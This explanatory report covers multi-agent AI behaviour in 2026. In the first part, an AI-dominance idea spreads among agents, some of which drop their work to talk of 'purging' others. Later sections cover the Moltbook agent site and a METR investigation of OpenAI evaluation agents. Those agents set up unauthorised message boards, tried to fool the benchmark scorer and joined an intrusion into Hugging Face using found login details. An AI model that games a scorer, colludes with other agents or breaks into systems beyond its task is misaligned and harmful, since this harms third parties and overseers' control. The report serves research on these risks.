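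Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more readily than harmful ones. The idea that AI systems should dominate people spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some agents that adopted these ideas dropped their coding work and talked about converting or "purging" the others, though truly harmful actions were rare. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune.

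A team of six is too small to show whether an idea could spread through a large network, so Papadopoulos and colleagues also passed ideas along chains of up to ten meetings between agents. If p is the probability that an infected agent infects another when they meet, the idea tends to spread exponentially when each agent meets more than 1/p others. For example, if p is 5% and each agent meets 10 others, an infected agent infects 0.5 others on average and the idea dies out. If each agent meets 40 others, an infected agent infects two on average, and the number of new infections doubles with each generation.

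Population size isn't part of this condition. It limits how many agents an idea can eventually reach, but the number of meetings determines whether the idea takes off. Cheaper tokens could raise both. In the chains, an idea could also keep spreading after losing its original content, as when a message about AI dominance turned into vague talk about preserving a protocol. Most of these results depend on ideas that the researchers had refined over many rounds to spread well, so they are better evidence of what an attacker might achieve than of what would arise by accident.

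Agents may also pick up bad habits from each other without deliberate messages. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports on more than 3,500 games between agents running on four models. Agents showed more anti-social traits after competitive games, and the effect was stronger when their opponents were malicious. Such traits would spread through a population only if the changed agents also changed others.

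### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its homepage soon listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Since there were fewer posts than agents, more than a million of the listed agents had never posted. Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of agents were interacting at the site's peak, at most a few per cent of the total.

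The agents probably had far fewer owners than accounts, since one person can set up many accounts. The homepage figures don't show the number of owners, because linking an agent to a human operator was optional. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) mentions reports that the site did little or nothing to verify whether a person or an agent was running an account.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society without human participants. The site was meant to work that way, but people strongly influenced what appeared there. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that people got around the site's checks to run large spam campaigns.

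*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of agents' activity to separate those that ran on their own from those that people were prompting. The posts that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, new religions and manifestos against humanity, came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of direct human prompting. The more autonomous agents rarely held conversations. When one agent commented on another's post, the other almost never reciprocated, and the rate of reciprocation was 23 times lower than in human social networks.

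*Form Without Function* (2026) found that 97.9% of agents on Moltbook never posted in a community that matched their own profile. About 80% of the links on the site were in comments, in a pattern that looked like automated spam. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may have imitated human social media only superficially, without sustained exchanges.

The large number of agents on Moltbook seems to have changed little beyond the volume of text. A person with one agent and a prompt could have produced most of what alarmed readers, and a person with many accounts could have produced the spam. Moltbook is good evidence that people will connect huge numbers of agents to a public site within weeks, but poor evidence of what those agents would do if they worked together.

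### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Agents did work together in an OpenAI evaluation that July. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation, on ExploitGym. In this test, an agent must use a given flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the records of about 1,300 agents and the messages they exchanged.

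Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. More than 50 were leaving messages within a few hours of the first one on the main board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

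The agents organised themselves quickly. They chose names, set up mailboxes, divided the work into projects and agreed on ways to claim a job or veto a risky step. One agent with a large budget handed out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled had at some point received work that originated with this agent. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. The system sometimes broke down, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead.

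METR had an AI model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's automatic scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

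About 60% of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 already on the board joined in. METR describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

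### Whether one agent would have done the same

Individual agents made several of the main breakthroughs. One found working login details for Hugging Face and later a way to read files on its servers, and another gained deeper access. A single agent with enough time might have managed all of this. But the agent that first suggested looking for login details wasn't the one that found them, and hundreds of others switched to the attack once they saw it was working.

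A group of agents can do experiments that are useless to a lone agent. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the scorer responded. Some agents therefore arranged for information about the scorer to reach the message board after their runs had ended. Others risked failing their tasks to test an idea for the group. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

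METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination served the agents' goals and how much distracted them. By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer, but they didn't need one. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in his summary that the agents had worked out within four hours how to produce the hidden codes. They believed that the scorer would read their records and reject any codes obtained this way. OpenAI ran no such check, so submitting the codes would have earned full marks.

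Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past an obstacle that didn't exist. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They shared the mistake because they had read the same paper about the test, and none of the copies corrected it. The group could do far more work than one agent, but it may not have had much more independent judgement.

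The communication did not take an extremely rare event to start. Agents had set up a different message board about five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board didn't know about it. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised boards in training since May. A smaller evaluation might well have produced a board too, but the large one had enough agents to keep several projects going at once and to replace agents whose runs ended. One researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may help explain why they cooperated so readily.

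The details are somewhat uncertain because the investigators had six days on site and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the records. They caught several of the model's errors and expect they missed others. They think the analysis may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

### From hundreds of agents to millions

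Millions of agents with many owners would differ from these groups in ways that a larger experiment of the same kind wouldn't reveal. Most of the experiments used copies of one model with nearly identical instructions, and the naming games paired agents at random. Real deployers choose different models, write their own instructions and connect their agents to particular customers and suppliers. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect ideology to persist less easily in such a mixed population. But a mixed population can also contain the weak models and careless set-ups needed for an idea to start spreading.

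Researchers can avoid the cost of large experiments by measuring single agents and calculating what a population would do. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this works better for AI agents than for people, because a model given the same prompt behaves the same in a test as in a group. Flint and colleagues' simulations of the naming game support this. The approach requires researchers to know which prompts the agents will see and what choices they will have. In the naming game, agents chose between two words. In the OpenAI incident, agents invented mailboxes, vetoes and signatures within days, and researchers would not have included these among the choices they measured.

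Small experiments also miss rare outcomes, as a developer's pre-release tests can. Incidents have the opposite problem, since people investigate them when something has gone wrong. METR's report shows that agents can coordinate an attack, but not how often large groups would do so. METR mentions that agents at other companies had also created unauthorised message boards, so that behaviour isn't unique to OpenAI.

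The two events of 2026 also did not combine many owners with sustained cooperation between agents, the combination that matters most for population-level scenarios. Moltbook had many owners, but its agents did little sustained cooperation. The agents in the OpenAI evaluation cooperated intensively but all ran on one company's systems. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and OpenAI later deactivated the model that had made up most of the group. If the 1,200 agents had been open-weight copies belonging to 1,200 different people, Hugging Face could still have locked them out, but no single company could have shut them down.
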